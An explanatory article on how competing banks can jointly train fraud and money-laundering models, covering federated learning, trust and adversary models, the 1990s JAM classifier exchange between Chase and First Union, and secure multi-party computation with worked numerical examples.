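# Training machine-learning models across banks that do not trust one another

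## Why banks would train together and what each would have to trust

In cross-bank machine learning, several banks train one statistical model, and each holds only part of the relevant evidence. Banks use such models to score card payments for fraud, flag transfers that may be money laundering, and estimate whether a borrower will default. Two US banks exchanged fraud classifiers in the 1990s. Since 2016 the usual approach has been federated learning, in which participants keep their own data and exchange changes to the model instead of records. Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, has tried it with some of its members.

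Much of the technique resembles what any large company does when it spreads a training job over many computers. Here, though, the computers belong to competing banks, and no bank can inspect another's data centre to check what happened there.

### What training a model involves

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In *Federated Learning*, a project of the Technical University of Munich and the consultancy d-fine, Fritsch, Halder and colleagues built a model that estimates the probability that a bank's business customer will default within a year. They had 767,431 records from 14 countries, each with up to 42 facts about a customer, such as average balance and revenue growth. In the simplest version, logistic regression, the formula multiplies each fact by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

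Training is the search for good weights. It starts from arbitrary ones and compares the model's answers with what really happened to each customer. A loss function turns each error into a number, which is small if the model gave a 90% chance of default to a customer who did default, and large if it gave 2%. The average loss over all records, $J(w)$, measures how bad the weights $w$ are. Its gradient, $\nabla J(w)$, lists for every weight how fast the average loss rises as that weight rises. So the training program moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

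$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \gamma \, \nabla J(w_{\text{old}})$$

The learning rate $\gamma$ sets the length of the step. The update is the difference between the new weights and the old ones. The program repeats the step, often thousands of times, until the loss stops falling.

This calculation splits easily. The average loss is an average over records, so its gradient is one too. If $K$ machines hold the records, with $n_k$ of the $n$ records on machine $k$, and $g_k$ is the gradient on that machine's records alone, then, as Fritsch and colleagues write it,

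$$\nabla J(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} \, g_k$$

Suppose one machine has 600 records and finds a gradient of 0.5 for some weight, while another has 400 and finds 1.0. The combined gradient is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.7, exactly what a single machine with all 1,000 records would have found. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls by 0.07. No record had to move. (Federated averaging, the standard recipe between organisations, lets each holder take several steps before the averaging, and the match is then only approximate.)

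The sum is correct only if each machine reports its true gradient. If the second machine had reported 100 instead of 1.0, the combined figure would have been 40.3, and the weight would have changed by far too much. Inside one bank, the main worry is broken hardware. The bank owns all the machines, a single security team controls who can log in to them, and the same legal entity bears any loss, so nobody gains by cheating. An engineer who doubts one machine can also rerun the step with its records on another.

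That last check disappears between organisations. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey from Google and two dozen other institutions, compares the two situations. In a data centre, any of up to about 1,000 machines can read any part of the data, and the operator can reshuffle it at will. When organisations train together, typically 2 to 100 of them, each stores its own data and cannot read anyone else's. Writing on finance sometimes still assumes the trust that exists inside a data centre. *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (Kennedy, Hilal and Momeni, 2025) defines this kind of training as collaboration among a small number of "trusted institutions". Treating rival banks as already trusted assumes away most of the difficulty.

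### What a bank gains from the others' data

One reason for banks to train together is that confirmed examples of financial crime are scarce. To train a fraud model, a bank needs past cases labelled as fraud or not. *Federated Machine Learning in Anti-Financial Crime Processes* (2020), from the US research organisation FinRegLab, gives the example of a bank with 10 cases of some type of illicit activity, against 500 across all the members of a group. The figures are hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible. Labels for money laundering are especially poor because law enforcement does not generally tell banks which of their reports it confirmed. Banks therefore train their laundering models largely on their own suspicions.

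The other reason is that launderers use several banks on purpose. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its report on data sharing, *Partnering in the Fight Against Financial Crime* (2022), states that a single institution sees only some of the transactions, and that criminals exploit this by layering their money through several institutions.

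In an invented example, a cleaning firm has its account at Bank A, and its owner has paid in €9,400 of drug money as if it were takings. On Monday the firm transfers the €9,400 to a supplier at Bank B. On Wednesday the supplier transfers €9,200 to a consultancy at Bank C. On Friday the consultancy pays the cleaning firm €9,000 "for services". The cleaning firm now has the money back, less the €200 each helper kept, and an invoice to account for it.

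Bank A's records show a customer that paid a supplier and later received money from a client, which is ordinary business activity. Bank B's show a business that received a payment and then paid a contractor, and Bank C's look much the same. Because the banks at both ends of a transfer record it, each bank has a record of only two of the three transfers in the circle. Bank A has no record of Wednesday's transfer, which was between two companies that are not its customers, and without it nothing connects Monday's payment with Friday's.

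Other banks' data can also clear people of suspicion. If Bank B could confirm that the supplier had a real warehouse and forty other customers, an odd-looking transfer might turn out to be normal. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) attributes both false alarms and missed laundering to the separation of banks' records.

### Measuring whether a model catches anything

Those two kinds of error need separate measures. Suppose 20 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and a model raises 40 alarms, of which 12 are right. Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 12/40, or 0.30. Recall is the share of frauds that the model caught: 12/20, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two:

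$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.30 \times 0.60}{0.30 + 0.60} = 0.40$$

It ranges from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a model cannot get a good score by flagging everything or by flagging only one obvious case.

Accuracy, the share of all payments that the model classified correctly, is almost useless here. The model above made 36 mistakes in 10,000 payments, for an accuracy of 0.9964. A model that never raises an alarm would make only 20 mistakes and score higher, at 0.998. *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports one model with an accuracy of 0.998 and an F1 of zero on a synthetic dataset in which laundering is very rare. Two other models both had an accuracy of 0.9997 on that dataset, but their F1 scores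 were about 0.16 and 0.48. Precision is low in practice. Kennedy and colleagues cite an estimate that over 98% of laundering alerts are false, which would put precision below 0.02.

These measures can be used to assess the benefit of searching across institutions. Tian and colleagues searched real transactions between the payment platform Alipay and E-Commerce Bank for groups of accounts that scatter money and gather it again elsewhere, a pattern that can look normal inside each institution. They drew 100 of the detected groups at random. In 59, more than half of the accounts were already known to be illicit; 39 more contained at least one such account, and two were not laundering groups. That is good precision by the standards of the field, but the recall is unknown because nobody knows how many groups the search missed.

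In *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) split a synthetic payment network into 4, 8, 16 and then 32 separate holdings. As the holdings shrank, F1 approached zero both for models that each holder trained alone and for a jointly trained model that discarded the payments between holders, so a shared model may not be enough by itself. The largest gain came from keeping those payments, which the banks at both ends already record. The result still needs testing on real banks' data, but it suggests that a bank should get what it can from its own ledger before asking what the others would have to reveal.

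### Records, models or processors

Cooperating banks can pool records, models or processors. Singapore's banks pool records on COSMIC, a platform where, according to FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026), a statute protects the information they share. Banks can also keep their records in-house and pool models, either finished ones or the updates that federated learning produces. Or they can pool processors for a training job that is too large or too expensive for one bank. A bank that lends processors may contribute no data, and the others mainly need to know that its machines did the work.

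Pooling updates exposes less than pooling records, but it still exposes some information. Avent and colleagues note that plain federated learning has no formal privacy guarantee, and that someone who knows the previous model and one participant's update can sometimes infer a record used to compute that update.

### Five questions of trust

"Can we trust the other banks?" is too vague to guide a design because it combines at least five questions, and a good answer to one may not help answer the others.

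1. Privacy: can the others learn my customers' data or my business secrets?
2. Truth: are the others' contributions true?
3. Participation: do they contribute at all?
4. Coordinator: can I trust the party that sends out the shared model and combines the updates?
5. Computation: did everyone run the computation we agreed on?

Privacy has received the most attention, and it covers the banks' own business information as well as their customers' data. US law has allowed banks to share information about suspected money laundering since 2001, but FinRegLab found that they share little because they worry about privacy, information security and competition, and are unsure how the law applies. A bank may fear that its model updates will show a rival where its losses are.

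Each bank would have to trust the others both to supply accurate data and to run the training program correctly, and these are easy to confuse. A bank can run the agreed program exactly, but on carelessly labelled records. Another bank with excellent records may stop training early to save money. Requiring a proof that the program ran correctly would detect the early stopping but not the bad labels.

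A bank can free ride by sending back the model it received with a little noise added, so that it gets the shared model without contributing anything. *FedPoP* (2025) describes a way for a participant to prove that it took part in training, but explicitly leaves false updates out of scope, so the proof does not show that the participant's update was genuine. Evidence on how banks behave comes mostly from partnerships that share intelligence, not models. FATF reports that engagement is often sporadic and of variable quality where those partnerships are voluntary and unrewarded. To encourage participation, Chinese Taipei gives a letter of recognition to institutions that upload information for the first time or upload good information.

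FinRegLab lists a vendor, a central bank and a law enforcement agency as possible coordinators, and a bank might not trust them equally. Technical papers often just assume how far the coordinator can be trusted. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) takes the coordinating server to be fully trusted. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) justifies its main assumption, that the server does not conspire with participants, on the grounds that large, heavily regulated organisations tend to run the servers, while the participants may be anonymous individuals. That argument is weak for banks, because the participants are heavily regulated too and the coordinator may be a small vendor. A dishonest coordinator can also do things a participant cannot. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) considers one that sends different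 models to different participants and learns about their data from how the updates differ.

Banks can give the coordinator very little information that it could leak or misuse. In Mexico, banks exchange warnings about flagged clients through a central node. According to Mexico's account to FATF, the node handles only agreed category codes and hashes, which are scrambled codes computed from personal details, and stores nothing.

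### Kinds of adversary

How hard these questions are depends on how badly a party might behave. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may send anything. *VFEFL* (2025) gives the examples of random weights, weights crafted to damage the shared model, and badly formed encrypted data that makes decryption fail for everyone.

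Colluding parties, whether curious or malicious, combine what they know. Suppose three banks send updates of 4, 7 and 5 for some weight through a protocol that reveals only the total, 16. Neither of the first two banks can work out the third bank's update alone, but together they can subtract their 11 from the total to get 5. *VFEFL* requires at least two honest participants, as would any scheme that reveals a sum, because if all but one participant collude, they can calculate the remaining participant's update in the same way.

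A self-interested party does whatever benefits it most. It will follow the protocol while the burden is small, and hold back its best data if the main beneficiary is a competitor. This is probably the most realistic description of a bank, which has a licence to lose and little reason to sabotage a fraud model that it also uses. *SMTFL* (2025) gives the usual classification of parties as honest, semi-honest (also called honest-but-curious) and malicious, which leaves out self-interested ones. The omission matters because payments and penalties can change how a self-interested party behaves, but would do little against one intent on causing damage.

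According to *SMTFL*, most studies assume either that everyone is semi-honest or that only the participants, never the coordinator, are malicious. *FuSeFL* (2025), designed for hospitals and financial institutions among others, protects updates from curious parties but does not defend against corrupted updates. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts the defences in more than 200 papers into security-enhancing and privacy-preserving techniques, though free riding does not fit neatly into either group.

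The table matches the main methods to the questions they address.

| Method | What it does | Questions it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning alone | Keeps records with their owners | Privacy, in part |
| Secure multi-party computation (MPC) | Computes a joint result while no party sees another's input | Privacy, coordinator |
| Secure aggregation | Shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates | Privacy, coordinator |
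| Differential privacy | Limits how much any one record can change what the parties release | Privacy |
| Robust aggregation | Combines updates by a rule, such as the median, that a few bad ones cannot move far | Truth |
| Contracts, audits and rewards | Make honest contribution pay and breaches cost | Participation, truth in part |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proves that a computation on hidden data was correct | Computation |
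| Trusted execution environment (TEE) with attestation | Runs the program in a sealed area of a processor, which signs a statement of what is running | Computation, coordinator, privacy |

FATF found in 2026 that most of the partnerships it surveyed did not yet use privacy-enhancing technologies in their operations, and it says these tools cannot make up for a missing legal basis or a lack of trust. The methods also conflict with one another. For example, a coordinator must see the updates 4, 7 and 5 individually to take their median, but secure aggregation shows it only their sum, 16.

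## Two banks exchange fraud classifiers, 1995 to 2000

The first serious attempt at learning across banks was JAM (Java Agents for Meta-learning), a project at Columbia University in the late 1990s. Each bank would use its own records to train fraud classifiers, which label payments as fraudulent or legitimate. It would then send the classifiers to other banks, which would combine them with their own. Unlike in federated learning, the banks would exchange models only once, after training had ended. Chan, Fan and colleagues argue in *Distributed Data Mining in Credit Card Fraud Detection* that banks may share such models even where they cannot share information about customers.

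The US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation funded the work. According to a National Science Foundation grant record (1996), the foundation's share was $153,650 over three years, and the Financial Services Technology Consortium, an industry body, supplied the real data.

*JAM* (Stolfo, Prodromidis and colleagues, 1997) describes a network of sites, each with its own database and learning programs. A central manager checked the identity of any site trying to join and kept the list of members. Sites sent classifiers directly to one another and each site combined them for itself, so no coordinator had to build or hold a joint model.

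### The records

Two members of the consortium, Chase and First Union, each supplied 500,000 card transactions from October 1995 to September 1996. About 20% of Chase's transactions and 15% of First Union's were fraudulent, far more than in ordinary card traffic. Chan and colleagues suspected that the banks had sent cases they found hard to judge, perhaps after filtering out the easy ones.

Each record had about 30 fields, including the amount, time, merchant type, account age and a score from a commercial fraud-detection system. The researchers could not publish the full list because of a non-disclosure agreement. They also could not group payments by account, so they trained their models to detect general signs of fraud without considering what was normal for a particular customer.

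The researchers had both banks' records and ran all the sites themselves, so Chan and colleagues write of "two simulated banks". The experiments could show whether one bank's classifiers worked on the other's payments, but neither bank had to rely on a competitor.

### Learning from other models' predictions

Prodromidis and Stolfo (1999), in *Agent-Based Distributed Learning Applied to Fraud Detection*, first tested the method inside each bank:

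1. They divided the bank's records into twelve parts and gave two parts to each of six sites. Chase's parts were calendar months. First Union's records were too unevenly spread over the year for that, so its parts were random.
2. They ran five learning algorithms on every part. Three of these (ID3, C4.5 and CART) build decision trees, Ripper writes if-then rules, and naive Bayes combines the evidence from each field as if the fields were independent. This made 60 classifiers per bank, ten at each site.
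3. Each site imported the 50 classifiers made at the other five sites.
4. The site ran all 50 on one of its two parts and recorded their predictions beside the true labels.
5. On that list of predictions and labels it trained a second-level model, the combiner, and then tested the combiner on its other part.

Each site left out its own ten classifiers because it had trained them on the same records, which would have made them look better than they were.

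Training a model on the predictions of other models is called meta-learning. A small invented case shows how it differs from taking a vote. Three imported classifiers, A, B and C, give these predictions for four payments:

| Payment | A | B | C | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fraud | fraud | legitimate | fraud |
| 2 | fraud | legitimate | fraud | legitimate |
| 3 | legitimate | fraud | fraud | legitimate |
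| 4 | fraud | fraud | fraud | fraud |

A majority vote would flag all four payments and be wrong about two. A combiner could learn the rule "fraud if both A and B predict fraud", which classifies all four correctly and does not use C. Stolfo and colleagues published a rule of exactly this form from a combiner they had trained on card data in 1997.

Those early experiments used records from a single bank, split into subsets. The best individual classifiers caught 80% of frauds and wrongly flagged 16% of legitimate payments. Combining the three classifiers whose errors were least alike also caught 80% of frauds, but reduced false alarms to 13%. Combining the four most accurate classifiers instead raised false alarms to 19%. Models that make the same mistakes add little to one another, so another bank's models might help because they are trained on data from different customers and perhaps different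 thieves.

### Bridging two record formats

When the banks exchanged classifiers, each site also imported the other bank's 60, so its combiner worked with 110. But a classifier runs only on records with the fields it expects, and the two banks' formats differed in two ways.

Both banks had a field that counted how often some event had happened, but they counted over different periods. The researchers used a linear formula to convert First Union's figures to Chase's definition. *Meta-learning in distributed data mining systems*, by Prodromidis, Chan and Stolfo, gives the example of tripling a ten-minute count to estimate a thirty-minute count.

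Chase also recorded two numerical fields that First Union did not. First Union's classifiers could ignore these fields when they ran at Chase, but Chase's classifiers needed them when they ran at First Union. The researchers therefore used Chase's records to train "bridging agents", small models that estimated each missing field from the fields both banks had. First Union's sites ran these models first and passed the completed records to Chase's classifiers.

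Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a bank may not want to send a bridging model if the field is proprietary. The bank can instead train a second classifier on only the common fields and send that, but it loses whatever the extra fields contributed.

### Counting money instead of errors

Fraud losses vary with the amount of the payment, and investigating an alarm takes staff time. After consulting a bank representative, the researchers adopted a simple cost model. If $a$ is the amount of a payment and $Y$ the fixed cost of an investigation, then

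$$\text{savings} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the payment is not flagged, or } a \le Y \\ a - Y & \text{if it is flagged and fraudulent} \\ -Y & \text{if it is flagged and legitimate} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an investigation costs $75, and a batch of payments contains one fraud of $600 and three of $90. A classifier that catches only the three small frauds makes one error and saves 3 × $15 = $45. Another that catches only the large fraud and raises two false alarms makes five errors but saves $525 − $150 = $375.

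The real fee was a trade secret. In *Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection*, Stolfo, Fan and colleagues (2000) compare it to the lowest height a radar can cover, because a thief who knew the fee could keep every theft just below it.

Standard learning algorithms reduce the number of errors, regardless of what each error costs. Most of the Chase classifiers were good at catching frauds that cost little. The naive Bayes classifiers were less accurate than those trained with Ripper or C4.5 but saved far more money. Combiners made the problem worse because they were also trained for accuracy, so they favoured the classifiers that were most often right.

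Prodromidis and Stolfo therefore pruned the collection, discarding some classifiers before training the combiner. Fifty classifiers allow $2^{50}$ selections, too many to try, so they used shortcuts such as ranking the classifiers by the savings each achieved alone, or preferring ones that disagreed with each other. Pruning requires only each classifier's predictions on the site's own records, not access to its inner workings.

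### What the exchange gained

The table shows the results of the naive Bayes combiner, which saved the most at both banks. The percentages in brackets are shares of what a perfect classifier would have saved, which was $1,470K at Chase and $1,085K at First Union. For the pruned rows, Prodromidis and Stolfo selected one set of classifiers for accuracy and another for savings.

| Classifiers combined | Chase, accuracy | Chase, savings | First Union, accuracy | First Union, savings |
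|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own 50 | 88.65% | $818K (56%) | 96.21% | $944K (87%) |
| The bank's own, pruned | 89.33% | $903K (61%) | 96.57% | $950K (88%) |
| Both banks' 110 | 88.03% | $800K (54%) | 96.32% | $963K (89%) |
| Both banks', pruned | 89.13% | $903K (61%) | 96.44% | $963K (89%) |

Chase gained nothing from First Union's classifiers. Before pruning, adding them reduced Chase's savings with all five types of combiner. After pruning, the best selection had five classifiers and saved $903K whether or not First Union's were available, which suggests that pruning removed all of First Union's. Prodromidis and Stolfo explain that the two fields missing at First Union were important for recognising fraud at Chase, so classifiers trained without them were weak there. Chan and colleagues report a small gain for Chase, from $870K to $877K, but both figures are below the $903K that five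 of Chase's own classifiers saved.

First Union benefited with every type of combiner. The increase in savings was modest, between $19K and $38K before pruning. Accuracy improved more. With Ripper as the combiner, it rose from 96.53% to 98.05%, which removed over 40% of the errors. The gain depended on the bridging agents. Without them, Chan and colleagues found savings of $942K, slightly less than First Union achieved alone. The agents computed the estimated fields from fields First Union already had, so the estimates added no new facts about a payment, but they let Chase's classifiers work on complete records.

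Stolfo and colleagues concluded in 2000 that models shared among banks could substantially improve on commercial fraud detection, but their figures support a narrower claim. The only commercial system they could test was Chase's, which saved at most $682K on the same data, even with the best alarm threshold chosen in hindsight. Chase's own classifiers saved considerably more, and exchanging classifiers with the other bank did not increase those savings. Chan and colleagues caution that the commercial system may have been designed around a different measure of cost. Its score was also one of the fields in Chase's records, so the new classifiers may have been able to use it.

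The unusually high share of fraud in the data also helped. Chan and colleagues tested their method at lower fraud rates by removing frauds from Chase's records, using only Chase's own classifiers. With 10% fraud, their method still saved much more than the commercial system. At 1% it was no better, and at 0.1% neither saved any money. The false alarm rates from 1997 show why. Among 10,000 payments with 10 frauds, a classifier that catches 80% of frauds and flags 13% of legitimate payments would find 8 frauds and raise about 1,300 false alarms, each of which the bank would have to pay to investigate. Chan and colleagues suggest that a bank could first clear low-risk payments with detectors based on each customer's habits, which would raise the share of fraud among the remaining payments.

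The exchange experiments also ignored the delay before a bank learns whether a card payment was fraudulent. This takes about two months, because the customer first has to receive the bill and then has a month to pay it. Chan and colleagues respected the delay in their tests on lower fraud rates, but in the exchange experiments the site with Chase's records from October 1995 used classifiers trained on payments made as late as September 1996. A bank in 1995 would have had only classifiers trained on older payments, and thieves change their methods, so live savings would probably have been lower.

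### What the banks would have taken on trust

Prodromidis and Stolfo treat an imported classifier as a black box, which a bank can judge only by its predictions. Each site tests imported classifiers on its own labelled payments, and prunes or gives little influence to those that are carelessly built or badly matched, such as First Union's weak classifiers at Chase. But the tests cover only the kinds of payment in the site's records. A dishonest bank could send a classifier that does well on ordinary payments but always passes those to one particular merchant, and JAM had no defence against that. The central manager verified each site's identity, but this did not guarantee that the classifiers the site sent were safe.

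The imported classifiers were also programs that ran inside the receiving bank and read its payments. The JAM papers assume "a secured agent infrastructure" for running them. A bank's security staff would have wanted to know what else such a program could do, and whether it could send anything out of the bank.

The project also did not address the banks' incentives to take part. On these figures, First Union would have gained from the exchange, while Chase would have given a competitor useful models and received nothing of value. A self-interested Chase would have asked for payment or withheld its best classifiers, and First Union could not have told whether any were missing.

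The papers state that banks could share models without disclosing their proprietary data. The banks would have sent no records, but the project did not measure what a classifier revealed about the records used to train it. When the researchers printed a set of fraud rules in 1997, they were careful to replace the field names with letters. A bank that imported those rules would have needed the real names to apply them, and could then have seen which amounts and codes its competitor found suspicious.

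A decision tree can reveal details about a few individual records as well as general patterns. JAM included a viewer that displayed these trees, and Stolfo and colleagues published an example built from thyroid patients' records. In one branch, two particular test values lead to a diagnosis with a probability of 0.889. Eight patients out of nine would give that figure, so the branch may describe only nine people.

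## Computing on data that nobody reveals, 2000 to 2015 and since

Cryptographers wanted the parties to learn the joint result and nothing else, a stricter goal than that of JAM's researchers. In 2000 Lindell and Pinkas's *Privacy Preserving Data Mining* showed how two parties could train a decision tree on their combined databases without either seeing the other's records. They gave the example of a bank that wants to predict which loan applicants will be profitable, and used ID3, one of JAM's five learning algorithms.

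The general technique, secure multi-party computation (MPC), dates from the 1980s, when cryptographers proved that any computation could in principle run this way. Their method turns the computation into a circuit of simple logic gates and requires a short exchange of messages for every gate. Lindell and Pinkas considered this useless in practice for databases of many megabytes, so they looked for a way to do most of the computation outside the cryptographic protocol.

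### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

Additive secret sharing splits a number into random pieces, or shares, that add up to it. Suppose three banks want to know their combined losses from some type of fraud. In millions, Bank A lost 25, Bank B lost 40 and Bank C lost 10. The banks agree to count modulo 101, so the count returns to 0 after 100. Bank A picks two random shares, say 60 and 83, and needs a third that brings the total to 25. That share is 84, because 60 + 83 + 84 = 227, which is 25 more than twice 101. Bank A keeps one share and sends one to each of the other banks, which do the same with their figures.

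| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's 25 | 60 | 83 | 84 |
| Shares of B's 40 | 17 | 95 | 29 |
| Shares of C's 10 | 72 | 5 | 34 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 48 | 82 | 46 |

Each bank adds up its own column and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 176, which is 75 modulo 101, the correct total. Bank A has received a 17 from Bank B and a 72 from Bank C, but these are random numbers that would have been just as likely whatever those banks' losses were. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, and real systems use enormous ones. Secure aggregation applies the same idea to model updates.

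Addition is cheap because each bank works alone on the shares it already holds. Multiplying a hidden number by a public one is just as easy. The difficulty comes with multiplying two hidden numbers. If two parties hold shares of $x = x_1 + x_2$ and $y = y_1 + y_2$, then

$$xy = x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 + x_2y_2$$

and the two middle terms each combine one party's share with the other's, so the parties have to exchange messages.

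A common solution uses random numbers prepared in advance. The parties hold shares of two random numbers, $a$ and $b$, and of their product, but nobody knows the numbers themselves. To multiply $x$ by $y$, the parties announce the differences $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$, which reveal nothing because $a$ and $b$ are random. Then

$$xy = ab + d\,b + e\,a + d\,e$$

Since $d$ and $e$ are now public, each party can compute its share of the answer alone. With $x = 6$, $y = 7$, $a = 20$ and $b = 30$, the differences are −14 and −23, and the formula gives 600 − 420 − 460 + 322 = 42. Every multiplication uses up one prepared set of random numbers. If each product depends on the one before, the parties must also wait for a round of messages for each multiplication. Finding which of two hidden numbers is larger takes many such steps.

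### A decision tree from two databases

ID3 builds a tree from the top down. At each branching point it picks the field that best separates the classes, such as profitable and unprofitable customers. It measures this by conditional entropy, the uncertainty about a customer's class that remains when one knows the value of the field. For a field $A$ with values $a_j$, and classes $c_i$,

$$H(T \mid A) = \frac{1}{|T|}\left(\sum_{j} |T(a_j)| \ln |T(a_j)| - \sum_{j}\sum_{i} |T(a_j, c_i)| \ln |T(a_j, c_i)|\right)$$

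Here $|T|$ is the number of records, $|T(a_j)|$ the number with value $a_j$, and $|T(a_j, c_i)|$ the number of those in class $c_i$. The algorithm chooses the field with the lowest result.

The formula uses only counts, and each joint count is one bank's count plus the other's. If one bank has 300 profitable home-owners and the other has 500, they need to compute 800 ln 800 without either learning the other's number. Lindell and Pinkas therefore needed a secure protocol for only one small operation, which takes counts $v_1$ and $v_2$ from the two banks and gives each bank a random share of $(v_1 + v_2)\ln(v_1 + v_2)$. The protocol replaces the logarithm with a short polynomial, because such protocols handle additions and multiplications well.

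Each party adds up its shares for every field. A small circuit then compares the fields and reveals only the chosen one, which the finished tree would show anyway. The number of secure operations depends on how many values the fields can take, not on the number of records, so a bank with a million records does nearly all the counting by itself.

A detail as small as the order of two checks can still leak private information. ID3 stops branching when it runs out of fields, or when all the remaining records belong to one class. If no fields are left but the banks first check whether all their records belong to the same class, a bank with only one class learns whether the other bank has only that class too, which the finished tree would not have shown. Checking for remaining fields first prevents this leak. Lindell and Pinkas point out that a published version of ID3 does the checks in the order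 that leaks.

### Encrypted arithmetic and shared customers

Homomorphic encryption lets someone calculate with numbers while they remain encrypted. In an additive scheme like the one the Dutch project below uses, multiplying an encryption of 25 by an encryption of 40 gives an encryption of 65, and raising an encryption of 25 to the third power gives an encryption of 75. Whoever does this needs no decryption key and learns none of the numbers. Fully homomorphic schemes can also multiply two encrypted numbers, so they can run any computation, but much more slowly. Benchmarks in *ABY* (2015), a framework for combining MPC methods, showed that multiplication was much more efficient with oblivious transfer than with homomorphic encryption. In oblivious transfer, a receiver gets one of a sender's two messages without revealing which one it chose.

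Private set intersection finds the customers that two banks have in common without revealing the rest of either bank's list to the other. Exchanging hashes of account numbers is unsafe, because a bank could hash every possible account number and look for matches. In one classic method, each bank turns each customer's identifier into a number $h$ and raises it to a secret power, $a$ at one bank and $b$ at the other. The banks swap the results, and each applies its own power to what it received. Since $(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a$, a shared customer ends up with the same number on both lists, while the other entries look random. Each bank does learn which of its customers also use the competitor.

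### Danish farmers and Dutch payments

Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues report in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* that MPC had its first large-scale practical use in January 2008, in an auction for Danish sugar-beet growers. By 2015, Danish developers were testing it on bank lending. Many farmers had too much debt, and small and medium-sized banks had to decide which of them were still worth financing. Farmers do not have to publish their accounts. A consultancy had accounts for about 7,000 farms but had to keep them confidential, and the banks could not tell the consultancy which customers they wanted to check.

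The Alexandra Institute, a Danish research organisation, and the company Partisia built a prototype in which a bank splits a farm customer's figures into shares for two servers. Together the servers score the farm against the most efficient farms of its type. A score of 80% means the farm produces 80% of what it could with its labour, land and other inputs. Farms with similar debt ratios had widely different scores, so the scores gave the banks information that the ratios did not.

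An answer took 22 to 26 seconds on average, depending on the type of farm. Much of this speed came from work outside the cryptography. Only the most efficient farms affect a score, so the consultancy picked them out beforehand on its own computer, reducing 2,645 crop farms to 63. The timing also excluded the time needed to prepare random numbers for multiplication. The developers reused a fixed set, which is not secure, and estimated that preparing fresh ones would take 20 seconds to 2 minutes for each step of the calculation, depending on the protection against cheating servers. One step involved about 4,000 multiplications, and each answer needed several steps. Both servers were in the same data centre. With ten times the network delay, the calculation took three times as long.

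In the Netherlands, researchers from the institute TNO worked with staff of ABN AMRO, Rabobank and ING on a calculation across the banks' payment networks. Sangers, van Heesch and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Multiparty PageRank Algorithm for Collaborative Fraud Detection*, adapted the method that Google developed to rank websites. Imagine a coin that moves from account to account by following payments at random and occasionally jumps to any account in the network. An account's PageRank is the share of time the coin spends there. Apart from a correction for accounts that send no payments, the score of account $j$ is

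$$x_j = \frac{1-p}{n} + p \sum_{i \to j} \frac{x_i}{c_i}$$

where $n$ is the number of accounts, $p$ is 0.85, and $c_i$ is the number of accounts that account $i$ pays. A fraud model can use these scores to re-examine its alarms. For example, a fake employer that pays a borrower the same "salary" over and over, to make a loan application look good, lacks the network of payments that a real company has.

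The formula suits additive encryption because the bank that holds account $i$ knows $c_i$ and can do that division itself. It sends the encrypted result to the bank that holds account $j$, which adds up what it receives. No bank has the whole key, so after 50 rounds the banks decrypt the scores together, and each bank learns only the scores of its own accounts.

Sangers and colleagues ran this on randomly generated networks of at most tens of thousands of accounts, with up to four simulated banks on one machine. The scores were within 0.7% of the correct values. For three banks with ten million accounts each, they extrapolated a running time of 11 days, or about one day if programmers rewrote the software in a faster language. The one-day figure is uncertain because they applied the best speed-up for a single arithmetic operation, a factor of 17, to the whole computation, although they also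 assumed a cautious gain from more processor cores. A monthly update would be feasible at either speed. They left open whether the joint scores would catch more fraud, and planned to test this on the banks' real payments. Communications of the ACM later described a pilot by TNO, ABN AMRO and Rabobank that used a similar algorithm.

### The Spotixx and Roseman Labs platform

The most recent use of MPC among banks is in Germany. Spotixx, a Frankfurt company that makes anti-money-laundering software, and the Dutch MPC company Roseman Labs already run a platform for sharing information about fraud. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Spotixx und Roseman Labs bauen bankenübergreifende Betrugserkennung aus* (2026), a two-year project to extend it began on 1 October 2026, funded by the European programme Eurostars. Roseman Labs' *Beyond the Why*, a webinar announcement, lists two uses, both of which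 match records without training a model: a joint list of account numbers belonging to known money mules, who pass on stolen money, and a search for further mule accounts using the personal details of confirmed fraudsters.

In *Why interoperability is what really matters to banks now*, Roseman Labs' chief executive, Rodenburg, writes that three German banks use the platform, but does not name them or report how much fraud they have stopped. Roseman Labs' *Encrypted computing* describes an earlier trial in which the two companies worked with two Irish banks to check whether a client flagged at one bank also had links to the other.

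Larger German banks are moving in the same direction. Colliander (2026) reports in *Rivalerna går samman* that on 11 November 2026 Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and the savings banks' association DSGV announced a joint company through which banks can warn one another of fraud without handing over all their customer data. A DSGV official helped present the Spotixx platform that summer, but this does not show that the new company will use it.

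### What the guarantee leaves out

Lindell and Pinkas define a protocol as private if a program that knows only one party's input and the final output could produce a convincing imitation of every message that party received. The messages then add nothing to what the output already reveals. But the definition doesn't limit what the output reveals. If two hospitals had used MPC to build the thyroid tree that JAM's researchers published, both could still have read the branch that may describe only nine patients.

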